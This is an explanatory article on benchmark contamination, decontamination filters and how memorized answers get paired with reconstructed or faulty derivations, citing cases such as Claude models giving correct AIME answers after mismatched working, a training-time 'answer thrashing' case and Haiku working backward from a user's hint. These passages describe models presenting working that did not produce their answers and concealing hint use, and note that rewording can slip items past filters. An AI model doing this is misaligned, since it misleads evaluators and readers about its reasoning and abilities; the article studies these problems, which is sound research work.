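# Memorized benchmark answers paired with reconstructed derivations

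## Leaked test questions and answer-only grading

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, and so is much of the text that models train on, so a model may have seen a test question and its answer during training. It can then recall the answer and still write several lines of working that end in it. The result is a memorized answer with a reconstructed derivation, in which the working appears to have produced the answer but didn't.

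Memorized answers paired with reconstructed derivations are hard to catch, partly because of what happens inside the model. Test questions also get into training text in forms that the usual filters miss, and graders usually check only the final answer, not the working.

### The test and the training

A benchmark item is one test question and its official answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a school math problem as an example. Jack has a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, and 80 pages are one inch thick. How many pages does each book have on average? The official answer is 160.

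Models usually write a chain of thought on such a question, which is the working that comes before or alongside the final answer, such as "12 times 80 is 960, and 960 divided by 6 is 160." Writing out the steps helps with problems that take more than one, and many recent models write pages on hard problems. Most grading ignores this working. In final-answer grading, a program picks out the last answer, often from a marked box, and awards the point if it matches the official one. This is cheap and needs no human judge.

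A test item can leak into any stage of training. Pretraining adjusts the model on a very large body of text to make each next token (a word or part of one) slightly more probable given the text before it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces several responses to a problem, an automatic check grades each response by its final answer alone, and training makes the responses that passed more likely.

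These stages use varied data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its language model Claude Opus 4.5 lists public web text up to May 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Nobody can check a collection like that for test questions by reading through it.

### What leaks, and what a model can learn from it

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark item, or a close restatement of it, in a model's training data. This can happen by accident in quite different ways.

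If a document contains only Jack's question, a model can learn the wording, perhaps well enough to finish the question from its first half, but it can't learn the answer, 160, from that document. If the document also gives the answer but doesn't show how to reach it, the model can still learn to link the two. This is the simplest way a model comes to memorize an answer, meaning that it can give the answer because training linked it to the question, without needing the written steps. If the document includes a full solution, the model can learn the steps as well as the link. It may later reproduce that solution whole, or it may learn a method that works on other problems.

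Any of these can also leak in reworded form, with the same numbers and the same answer. The model then has no exact string to repeat, but Lan and colleagues argue that it can still learn a shortcut from the meaning of the question to its answer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, measured how common the word-for-word kinds of leak are. They built an index that can find exact strings in 46 terabytes of text in seconds. The text included the Pile (a training collection that ends in 2020), DCLM-baseline (a filtered web collection that ends in 2022) and raw web crawls from early 2025. For each of 24 benchmarks, they took up to 1,000 test items and split each question into overlapping 50-character strings, one starting at every word. They then computed the share of those strings that occur anywhere in the collection. An item counts as "dirty" if its share is 80% or more, "clean"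 if it is below 20%, and "suspicious" otherwise.

In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, were dirty, as were 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The highest figure was 40.1%, for the reading test SQuAD. For reading tests, the study searched for the passage but not the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may mean only that the collection contains Wikipedia.

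Mathematics benchmarks were cleaner, though less so in newer text. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was 0.2% dirty in DCLM-baseline and 5.5% dirty in the January 2025 crawl. Developers also use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition with 30 questions a year, as a benchmark. None of the 2024 questions appeared in the two older collections, because both predate the exam. Three of the 30 were dirty in the January 2025 crawl and one in the next. In that next crawl, GSM8K fell back to 0.8%, while MATH-500, another set of competition problems, rose from 0.6% to 7.8%. A single crawl is evidently a noisy sample, and a developer who pools many of them will collect more leaks than any one of these percentages suggests. Some benchmarks had no dirty items anywhere, including Humanity's Last Exam, a recent collection of expert-level questions.

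Xu and colleagues then had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, sort the dirty items by what the surrounding text contained:

| What the text held | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer put another way | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
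| False match | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The second row covers cases such as a research paper that combined a question about a hawk's prey and its answer, a gecko, into one statement. False matches come from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue.

When a question leaks word for word, its answer usually leaks too. The table probably understates how often this happens, because the sorting model was given only about 850 characters around one matching string, and an answer further down the page would have counted as missing. The table also has no row for full solutions, so a bare answer key and a page of careful working both count in the first row. The search matched exact text, including capitalization, so it provides almost no evidence about reworded questions.

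### How items get out

Most of the ways that test questions leak are innocent. The AIME leak that Xu and colleagues traced came from the website of Art of Problem Solving, an organization for mathematics students that publishes the exams and their solutions. Blog posts and research papers quote questions to show readers what a benchmark is like. One blogger, with permission, quoted a question from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Some MMLU questions happen to match questions on quiz sites.

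Repositories also spread test questions through datasets that reuse them. Most of the GSM8K matches came from a single dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. The dataset pairs GSM8K questions with faulty steps and wrong answers to test whether models notice errors. A model trained on it sees the test questions but learns the wrong answers, if it learns any, so this kind of contamination could lower its score.

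Reworded benchmark items can enter training data through online discussions that restate a problem. They can also enter through distillation, which means training one model on text generated by another. A model that has already learned a benchmark may well produce something close to it when a developer asks for practice problems. Lan and colleagues mention both routes, and also consider publishers who reword benchmark items to raise a score without triggering a detector. From the outside, deliberate and accidental contamination look the same.

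### Three filters

Developers try to remove test items from the training text before training begins, a step they call decontamination. In November 2025, Anthropic described its three-part procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 in more detail than most developers do.

The first is exact matching. Anthropic scanned the training text for exact copies of question-answer pairs and removed every document that contained five or more. This suits multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the typical leak is a file with hundreds of items in a row. The threshold presumably protects documents that match by chance, but because of it, this filter keeps a page about one problem even if the page copies the question and answer perfectly.

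The second filter is for longer items, which a document seldom reproduces in full. It splits every document and every evaluation into overlapping runs of 20 consecutive tokens (tokens 1 to 20, then 2 to 21, and so on). Anthropic dropped a document when more than 40% of the runs overlapped with any evaluation. The card doesn't specify which total the 40% refers to. If it is the document's runs, one problem copied into a long forum thread would be too small a share of the thread for the filter to catch it.

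Other developers use related filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any one test item. The filter in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model with open training data, gives rare runs more weight than common ones and handles items that consist of a question alone separately from items that come with an answer or a passage. *Hubble* (2025), which describes models built for research on memorization, reports a problem with very short items. The models' developers planted test items in the training text themselves, and they found that deleting every document that matched a very short item risked removing too much. They instead kept the documents and discarded the test items that already appeared in them.

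The third filter searches for canary strings, which are arbitrary sequences of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and drop every document containing them. According to a LessWrong post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and later benchmarks often included BIG-bench's string in their own. The filter's advantage is that it works regardless of how an item is worded. However, it misses copies that lack the string, and someone who copies a problem into a forum has no reason to include it.

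Canary strings also work only if developers filter for them. The same post reports that Google filters by the text of benchmark questions instead. A commenter with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models defends this as the stronger method, since it catches a question whether or not a canary string is attached. The post's author thinks it is weaker, and reports that both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce canary strings. Anthropic did filter for the strings, so some marked text must have reached Opus 4.5 anyway. That text may not have contained any test questions, because people also paste the strings into blog posts about evaluation.

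Rewording the question about Jack's books is enough to get it past the first two filters. In a version given by Lan and colleagues, Maria has a pile of tomes with a combined spine thickness of 12 inches, each inch corresponds to 80 pages, and the question asks for the mean number of pages in her 6 volumes. The answer is still 160. Exact matching finds no copy of the original question, let alone five pairs. The overlap filter needs a shared run of twenty words, and the longest run the two versions share is two words (for instance, "12 inches").

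Even less rewriting would get the question past the filter. The original has 35 words. If we count each word as a token, it contains 16 runs of 20 tokens, all of which include the twentieth word, the "one" in "80 pages is one inch thick". Changing that word to "an" breaks every run. Real tokens are often shorter than words, so the exact count would differ a little, but a short question is always this easy to get past a filter that looks for long runs.

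After filtering, Anthropic searched the training text by hand for fragments of the benchmarks it reports and confirmed low contamination for many of them. For AIME, it still found reworded questions, official solutions and model-generated answers. It attributes some of what the filters missed to differences in formatting. The official solutions are the most surprising of these, because they are neither obscure nor disguised. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reproduced these filters and tested them on known same-meaning duplicates of coding problems. The filters removed fewer than 1% of the duplicates.

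### What the grade leaves out

If filtering cannot keep test questions out of the training data, final-answer grading won't reveal that a model has recalled an answer, because it only compares the model's last answer with the official one. When the official answer is 160, a response earns the same point whether it derives 160, states it with no working, or recalls it and puts irrelevant arithmetic in front of it.

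How much this matters depends on the form of the answer. When a question asks for a proof, the steps are the answer, so a grader has to read them. A model could still have memorized the proof, but it must reproduce the whole of it. On tests like AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model didn't guess, but it doesn't show whether the model derived the answer or memorized it. The answer is also much easier to memorize than its derivation, which may run to a page. It holds about ten bits of information, very little for a model that has stored a fair part of the web.

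A model's score can't show whether it memorized an answer or reasoned its way there, but its written working sometimes can. Lan and colleagues' claim that the two are indistinguishable even when a model writes out its full working therefore seems too strong. On some questions from the 2025 AIME, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote faulty working and then stated the correct answer. The exam was held in February 2025, well within the period covered by the model's training data. A grader that checks only the final answer gives such a response full marks, just as it would if the working were sound. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the same exam, and Anthropic published the figure with a warning that contamination may have inflated it.

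## What counts as a memorized answer with a reconstructed derivation

Anthropic printed one of these AIME responses in full. The problem is to find the probability that a random subset of the positive divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has a least common multiple of 2025. Contestants submit m + n, where m/n is the probability in lowest terms. The Art of Problem Solving wiki page *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 7* gives the problem and three solutions.

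### The divisors of 2025

2025 is 3⁴ × 5², so each divisor contains zero to four 3s and zero to two 5s. That gives 5 × 3 = 15 divisors and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. The least common multiple of a subset is 2025 only if at least one member contains all four 3s and at least one, possibly the same one, contains both 5s.

It is easier to count the subsets that fail. Twelve of the divisors have fewer than four 3s, and 2¹² = 4,096 subsets draw only on those twelve. Ten divisors have fewer than two 5s, which gives another 2¹⁰ = 1,024 failures. But eight divisors fall short on both, and the 2⁸ = 256 subsets that draw only on those eight appear in both totals, so we add them back once. The number of subsets that work is

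2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904.

Dividing both parts of 27,904/32,768 by 256 leaves 109/128, and 109 + 128 is 237. The word "nonempty" in the question doesn't change the answer, because the empty set has no member with four factors of 3 and the subtraction has already removed it. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2025 AIME II Problem 7* notes in a parenthesis that any subset that qualifies is "automatically nonempty".

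Claude Opus 4.5 got most of the way to the answer by the same route. This model can write out its thinking before it responds, and here the thinking was one line that factored 2025. The response counted the 15 divisors and then applied inclusion–exclusion, the subtract-and-add-back count described above. It swapped two labels (2¹⁰ for the subsets that lack 3⁴ and 2¹² for those that lack 5²), but this didn't affect the total, 27,904. It then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which it had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. The model correctly found that this fraction was in lowest terms. Its last line set out to add the numerator and denominator, which sum to 60,671, but gave the result as 237.

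Neither 109 nor 128 appears anywhere in the response, so no line of it leads to 237. Anthropic's caption says that this suggests memorization.

### Three conditions

A response is a memorized answer with a reconstructed derivation if all of the following hold:

1. The model's training data contained the benchmark item or a restatement of it.
2. That training linked the question to the answer, so the model could give the answer without needing the written steps.
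3. The response presents the written steps as the way it reached the answer.

Exposure to the item is the easiest of these to establish, at least for a developer, who can search the training data. Outsiders usually have to infer it from what a model can reproduce. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro the opening words of a 1997 problem from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and asked for the first length in the problem. The prompt mentioned a rectangle ROMN but no numbers. Gemini correctly answered 11, and it is hard to see where that number could have come from except its training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied a set of initial conditions from a 1963 Putnam problem, but only after a second prompt told it that something was missing.

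A model that can reproduce a question may not have memorized its answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions, and each scored higher on the multiple-choice questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4 percentage points on average. Memorized answers could explain this, but questions that appear often enough to be reconstructed may also be more standard, and so easier even for a model that has never seen them. The study also compared larger and smaller models from the same provider. The questions that only the larger model got right were less familiar to it than its average question, by 6.5 points, and this held for all six pairs. The larger models' gains therefore don't seem to come mainly from questions they could reproduce.

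To show that a model has memorized the link between a question and its answer, a tester has to get the answer without the steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a study of where chain of thought helps, argues that memorization should narrow the gap between answering directly and writing out the working, because the model can reproduce an answer it would otherwise have to derive. This seems right, but the model may also work out a correct answer without writing the steps down, so the tester needs a further reason to think it didn't.

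Readers can check the last condition from the response alone. A response that gives a derivation and a final answer without mentioning that the model remembers the problem presents the derivation as the source of the answer. But the derivation may really be the source. Suppose a model has memorized 237 and also writes out the correct count, ending in 109/128. All three conditions hold, yet the steps may have produced the answer, in which case they aren't a reconstruction. The definition therefore needs a counterfactual condition that the model would have given the same answer if the steps had gone wrong. Readers can't tell whether this holds from a solution without errors. The transcript is useful because its steps did go wrong and the answer was still correct.

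### Cases on the border

Suppose instead that Opus 4.5 had reproduced one of the wiki's solutions from start to finish. This recited solution would come entirely from memory, but the model might be unable to recall 237 directly from the question, and might reach it only by reproducing the text before it. Each step would be valid and the last would yield the answer. A reader who checked the working would learn something true about the problem, and would be mistaken only about how much the model can do on its own.

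*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) checked Minerva, Google's mathematics model, for memorization by searching the training data for the test problems and their solutions, and by measuring how closely Minerva's solutions overlapped with the official ones. It found little evidence that memorization explained the model's performance. Measuring overlap works well for detecting recited solutions, because they share a lot of text with the originals. It is much less useful for detecting a memorized answer alone, because any correct solution would contain the same number.

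Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that a long chain of thought makes it easier for a model to recall a memorized answer, because the model first writes a lot of text related to the problem. They say they have no evidence for this. If they are right, a model recalls some answers only after writing steps, but those answers don't follow from the steps. A strict reading of "without needing the written steps" would exclude these answers. That seems wrong, because the steps only act as a cue, and faulty steps would presumably cue the answer about as well as sound ones. It is better to require only that the answer doesn't depend on the steps being correct.

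Recalling a method clearly falls outside the definition. Opus 4.5 surely learned inclusion–exclusion from its training data, but it still had to apply the method to the numbers in the question to get 27,904. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reports that recalled facts, such as the values of square roots and trigonometric identities, were crucial to Minerva's solutions, and counts this recall as part of good performance as long as the model puts the solution together itself. A model that remembers a method can use it again when the numbers in the problem change, which it can't do with a memorized 237.

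An answer openly presented as remembered also falls outside the definition. If Opus 4.5 had written that it recognized the question and that the answer was 237, it would have received the same undeserved point, but readers would have known the answer came from memory. Gemini's answer about the rectangle was also presented as remembered, although the prompt had demanded recall.

Models that think before they respond complicate this, because the thinking can reveal what the response leaves out. Anthropic describes a partly trained version of Opus 4.5 working on an ambiguous visual question. In its thinking, the model insisted that the answer was F, kept writing E as its final answer, and remarked that something was wrong with it. The response then gave a brief explanation for E, the expected answer. No test shows that the model had memorized E. If it had, the response would meet the definition,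 since it presents an explanation as the source of the answer, but anyone who could read the thinking would have had good reason to doubt that explanation.

An answer that a model finds by searching the web during a test isn't memorized, but it may still come with a derivation, and it inflates the score in the same way. Unlike recall, a search leaves a record that people can check. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on Humanity's Last Exam with search switched on, then flagged correct transcripts if the model had opened known answer-sheet sites, the phrase "last exam" appeared, or another Claude model judged that the answer came from online sources. People reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the confirmed cases as incorrect.

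Finally, a model can guess an answer and present the guess as if it had derived it. Arcuschin and colleagues found this on the 2024 Putnam, which came out after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off, tried a single set of values for n = 2, saw that it failed, claimed to have examined the constraints carefully, and concluded that only n = 1 works. That answer is correct, but the model can't have memorized it, given the exam's release date. An automated check flagged 17 responses with such shortcuts on that exam, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them.

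So bad working followed by a right answer doesn't prove that the model memorized the answer. But an important difference is that the bad step in the Putnam response leads to the answer the model gives, while the working in the AIME response leads to 60,671, which isn't the model's answer.

### Could the model have computed 237 silently?

Silent computation is the hardest case for the definition because it looks the same as recall from the outside. The model gives the answer without needing the written steps, yet the steps appear to have produced it. If the item also leaked, the exposure condition is met too. The only difference is that the model worked out the answer in its activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, instead of retrieving it. The transcript is a fair test of this distinction because its written work is one error away from the right fraction.

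After 27,904, the model only had to leave out the extra subtraction, cancel, and add. All four terms of the count share a factor of 2⁸, so the fraction reduces to (128 − 16 − 4 + 1)/128 = 109/128. If the model recognized this as an AIME-style problem, it may have dropped 60,671 because that is far too large for an AIME answer, but this would not explain how it found 237.

Models can do simple arithmetic without writing out the steps. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 12,000 random problems with two steps, each an addition or a subtraction, and had it answer directly. It got 69% right. Because the numbers were random, the model had no particular answer to remember, so it must have formed the intermediate value internally or found some shortcut. On another set of problems, its accuracy fell to 38% when both steps were subtractions, so a model of this size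 quickly becomes unreliable at this. Opus 4.5 is far more capable and can presumably do more.

Models also sometimes recover from mistakes without mentioning them. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B solve school math problems, changed a number partway through each correct solution, and had the same model continue from there. In some cases, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

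The match with the AIME transcript is only partial. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1, and the transcript's slip was 1. But GPT-4, the only one of the three tested in this experiment, recovered most often when the correct number already appeared earlier in the text, as 27,904 does here. Having the correct number there helped GPT-4's announced recoveries more than its silent ones, though. Memory may also have helped with some of the recoveries, because Yee and colleagues used public test sets.

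Arcuschin and colleagues searched for silent corrections in unaltered responses. On MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, their automated judge found them in 0.44% to 2.07% of correct responses, depending on the model. They couldn't rule out contamination as the cause, because their test questions were older than most of the models' training cutoffs. Some of the examples look like ordinary slips, though. In one, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y for the bananas in a basket, and two steps later used the correct 2 × 70 = 140. That response includes the line that repairs the mistake, but the AIME response has no such line and is still adding 27,903 when 237 appears.

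Other results make silent computation look less likely. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* found no sign that Qwen2.5-7B had formed the intermediate value before it started writing out its steps. So a model that can do a sum silently may not do so while it writes. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested open reasoning models and reports that Qwen3-32B lost 69 percentage points of accuracy on the 2025 AIME when filler text replaced its chain of thought. When the experimenters instead cut the models' chains short, accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose and fell with how often the remaining part already stated the answer. The AIME response states 237 only at the end.

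These models are weaker than Opus 4.5, and filler removes all of their working, whereas Opus could see most of the solution. The same study found that the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without their chains, and that the largest model solved the most. Larger models may do more reasoning without writing it out. But MATH-500 is public, so the models may also have memorized some of the answers, which they could give without a chain.

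The evidence from the training data is more direct. Opus 4.5 had probably seen Problem 7 in some form, because some AIME material got past Anthropic's filters, although the system card doesn't say whether that problem was among the ones found. All three solutions on the problem's AoPS Wiki page end in 237, so a single leaked copy of the page would have paired the question with its answer three times. The leaked material also included answers written by models. If any of them reached the correct answer through faulty working, the model had examples of this pattern to learn from.

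Exposure to a problem doesn't show that the model used what it had seen. Opus 4.5 averaged 92.77% on this exam over five trials without tools. Even if contamination inflated that figure, the model can probably solve Problem 7 properly, and it could have worked out the last step silently even if it had seen a leaked solution. The finding does remove the best objection to the memory explanation, that the model had never seen the problem.

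Anthropic also reviewed training transcripts and found that the model's reasoning was unfaithful in a similar way on roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions used in training. The model typically settled confidently on one answer in its thinking, then gave a different one in its final output. Anthropic believes the model most likely recognized these problems and returned the correct answer regardless of its reasoning. If the model switched because it had silently computed another answer, it should switch about as often on new problems as on familiar ones, but the card gives no rate for new problems.

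Memory still looks like the better explanation for 237. To compute it silently, the model would have had to keep the right fraction in its activations while it wrote down the wrong one, checked that one for common factors, and started to add its parts. That isn't impossible, so one response can't support a claim much stronger than "suggesting memorization." Asking for the answer with no working allowed, on both the original problem and a renumbered version, would help to separate the explanations. A model that computes silently should get both right, even though the renumbered version should defeat a model that only remembers 237. Anthropic's discussion of the transcript includes neither test.

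## How a memorized answer meets the written steps inside the model

A language model writes one token at a time, but it computes far more at each position than that token, and it can store an answer there before writing it. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the activations at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Attention, one of the operations inside a layer, copies information forward from earlier positions. If the question about Jack's books triggers recall of 160, activations that encode 160 can sit on the tokens of the question, and the model can draw on them hundreds of tokens later, even if 160 doesn't appear in the text in between.

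Models do prepare words in advance like this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations as it wrote rhyming poems. Before the model wrote the first word of a new line, its activations at the line break already represented several rhyming words that could end that line.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer can be predicted before it writes out any steps. They gave five small open models yes-or-no questions and recorded the activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the steps. For each model, they averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer yes, subtracted the average for no, and used the difference to score new questions, with higher scores predicting yes. They then measured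 how often a question later answered yes scored higher than one later answered no, so 0.5 is chance. This rate was above 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behavior. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps generally helped most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

So these models often lean toward an answer early when they could answer without the written steps, and a memorized answer should be an extreme case of that. But predicting the final answer from early activations doesn't prove that the answer was already settled. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B's early activations predicted its final answer with a score of 0.88, even though the steps helped, raising its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This method also can't distinguish an answer the model recalled from one it quickly worked out.

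### Two routes to a known answer

Jack's question describes a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to an inch. If a model already has the answer, 160, before it starts writing, that answer could steer its steps. Suppose it begins incorrectly with 6 × 80 = 480. To get from there to 160 it has to divide by 3, so it writes that the books stand in 3 equal piles and that 480 / 3 = 160. The question mentions no piles, and the 3 comes from dividing 480 by 160. Both calculations are correct and lead to the memorized answer, but the model made up the piles to connect them.

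Or the model could work through the steps without being influenced by the known answer, then give that answer in place of their result. For example, it might write 12 × 80 = 960, mistakenly write 960 / 6 = 150, and then conclude that each book has 160 pages, which doesn't follow from the earlier lines. The AIME response whose fraction added up to 60,671 but whose answer was 237 fits this pattern. If a model makes no mistakes in the steps, both routes produce the same correct solution.

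Cox and colleagues produced both patterns on purpose. They pushed a model toward the wrong answer by adding the direction that separated yes from no to its activations at every token it wrote. On one sports question, the push made the model write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and draw the conclusion that follows from that. In other cases, the model stated true premises but gave a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A third group of responses had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them either. This group grew as the push got stronger, which suggests that the push was simply damaging the model's reasoning.

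Pushing in a random direction of the same size also flipped some answers, but the yes-or-no direction always flipped more. However, the researchers also pushed at the final answer itself, so they may simply have forced out a different last word. That would make a conclusion that doesn't follow from the written steps much less interesting. The invented premises are harder to explain that way, because they come earlier in the text. When the researchers tried the method on a model trained to reason at length, they had little success changing its answers.

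### Working back from a hint

The clearest case of a known answer shaping the written steps comes from the Transformer Circuits Thread study. Its researchers broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations into features, which are recurring patterns that people can often label, and drew a graph of which features fed into which to produce a given token. They gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. In the prompt, they also wrote that the user had worked out the problem by hand and got 4.

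Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows that it worked backwards to this value by dividing the hinted 4 by 5. The features involved represented the hinted 4, the coming multiplication by 5, and division by 5. The researchers suppressed these features one group at a time, and each time the model's output moved away from 0.8. They also changed the hint, and the model consistently wrote steps that ended at the new number.

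These experiments matter because 0.8 looks plausible. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader who checked it with a calculator might take 0.8 for a rounded value. The researchers also tested the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate. Whatever the hint, it took the square root of 64, got 8 and reached the correct answer, although its working included some second-guessing. In this pair of examples, the hint determined the result only where the model couldn't do the step.

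The researchers call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a good idea beforehand of what they would find. They couldn't explain why the model attended to the hint, because their method doesn't trace what directs attention.

### The answer that kept coming back

During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic observed a case in which a known answer repeatedly replaced the result of the model's written steps. Asked for the area of a triangle, the model reached −(1/2)S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It flagged the error, recalculated, got 24 again and wrote 48 again. After several rounds, it wrote that its fingers were possessed. The final response multiplies both sides by −2, correctly states that S = 24, and then gives the area as 48 on the next line.

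In the model's system card (February 2026), Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and traces the 48 to a mislabeled training problem. The correct answer is 24, but the model had received more reward for saying 48 because the training data had the wrong answer. The 48 therefore didn't come from a leaked test question. Anthropic often saw this behavior on mislabeled problems and doesn't expect to see much of it outside training.

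The wrong label makes this episode more informative than most leaks could be. Silent computation is an unlikely explanation because the answer was wrong, the model had just derived the right one, and training records show that the wrong one was favored. Since 48 is twice 24, a single instance could look like a slip, but a slip wouldn't persist through that many corrections.

The internal evidence also suggests that the model had memorized the answer. Anthropic traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. It also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, on a token of the problem statement. One description read "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48." Such descriptions can be wrong, but this one fits the feature and the label.

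The transcript mostly keeps to one route, but near its start, the line straight after −(1/2)S = −12 reads S = 48, with a check mark. The memorized answer replaced the result of an intermediate algebra step, and the model then remarked that it was getting 48. If the model hadn't recalculated, a reader would have seen an ordinary arithmetic error that led to the final answer.

### Where a Qwen model recalls its answers

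Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied memorized answers that are mostly right, as is usual with leaked tests. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model whose benchmark scores rise even when it is trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. This rule is rough because a model can also improve on a question by luck or by laying out its answer better. They therefore used LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, as a control.

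The researchers located the trigger for recall in layers 18 to 20. When they restored part of those layers to its state before the training, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the leaked MATH-500 questions and from 88% to 72% on those from another benchmark, MinervaMath. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. The reverse experiment failed. A model that kept the new weights only in those layers scored 42% on MinervaMath, below the original model's 50%. The layers seem to trigger the recall without containing all of it. Puzzlingly, the original model already scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, although the researchers had chosen them because that model got them wrong, so the drops in accuracy are easier to trust than the scores themselves.

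Yan and colleagues sampled two responses to a single question whose answer is 4, and checked which token the model favored after each layer. In the response that correctly ended in 4, the signal for 4 was faint at layer 19 and strong at layer 23. In the other, the signal was weaker at layer 19, and the response ended in 3 even though layers 23 to 25 still favored 4. So a memorized answer can be present inside the model without appearing in the response. Whether it replaces the result of the written steps may depend on which signal is stronger when the model writes the answer.

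Since 4 is also the correct answer, the model could have produced the same push by computing the answer internally. The argument for memorization therefore depends on separate evidence that the question had leaked. Llama and OLMo models showed no signs of having memorized these tests, and they also lacked the pattern. A smaller model from the Qwen2.5-Math series showed it, and Yan and colleagues limit their claim to that family.

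### Tracing single tokens to the training text

Some bad steps in a chain of thought have nothing to do with the final answer. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present STIM, a method for detecting a more local kind of memorization. They applied it to OLMo 2, whose training text anyone can search. For each token in a reasoning step, STIM takes the model's 20 most probable candidates and counts how often each occurs in the training text in three contexts: directly after the same preceding words, near the most influential words of the question, and near the most influential words the model has already written. The score is the rank correlation between these counts and the model's probabilities. A high score means that the model tended to give higher probabilities to candidates that were more common in these contexts.

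In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote 5. The words "appearing 5" are frequent in the training text, and the score based on preceding words was 0.81, compared with 0.03 for the score based on the question. On GSM8K, preceding words were also the strongest influence for 67% of the wrong tokens. In a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with about 15% for a random token.

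STIM doesn't detect memorized answers. After "960 / 6 =", the token 160 should be more common in the training text than 150, so it would tend to score high whether the model recalled it, computed it or copied a familiar string. Li and colleagues found higher scores in correct steps than in faulty ones on questions in their ordinary form, and the opposite on questions with unusual numbers or formats. A wrong number in the middle of a derivation may just be a common phrase, so it isn't good evidence that a memorized answer influenced the steps.

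### From hints to memory

Much of the evidence that a known answer can shape written steps comes from hints, because testers can add a hint, change it or take it away. A hint is in the prompt, however, and a memory is in the model's weights. To get from one to the other, we need an argument like this:

1. A model that finds an answer in its prompt can write steps designed to reach it.
2. It usually doesn't say so.
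3. A memorized answer is available before the model writes its steps, just as a hint is.
4. The model uses a memorized answer the way it uses a hint.

If all four are true, a model with a memorized answer will write steps designed to reach it and present them as its reasoning.

The Haiku experiments show that models can work back from a hint, at least in one kind of problem. Cox and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models revealed their use of a hint in fewer than 20% of samples. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this proves less than it seems to, because any explanation in words has to compress a computation spread in parallel across the whole model, and leaving something out doesn't make the explanation unfaithful. This is a reasonable defense of a chain that omits a hint, but a weak one for Haiku's, which also presented 4 divided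 by 5 as a cosine.

There is some direct evidence that memorized answers are available early. The "say 48" feature was active before the model had written anything. But a hint is in the prompt on every run, whereas a model may recall a memorized answer on only some runs. The Qwen model, for example, answered the same question with 4 on one run and 3 on another.

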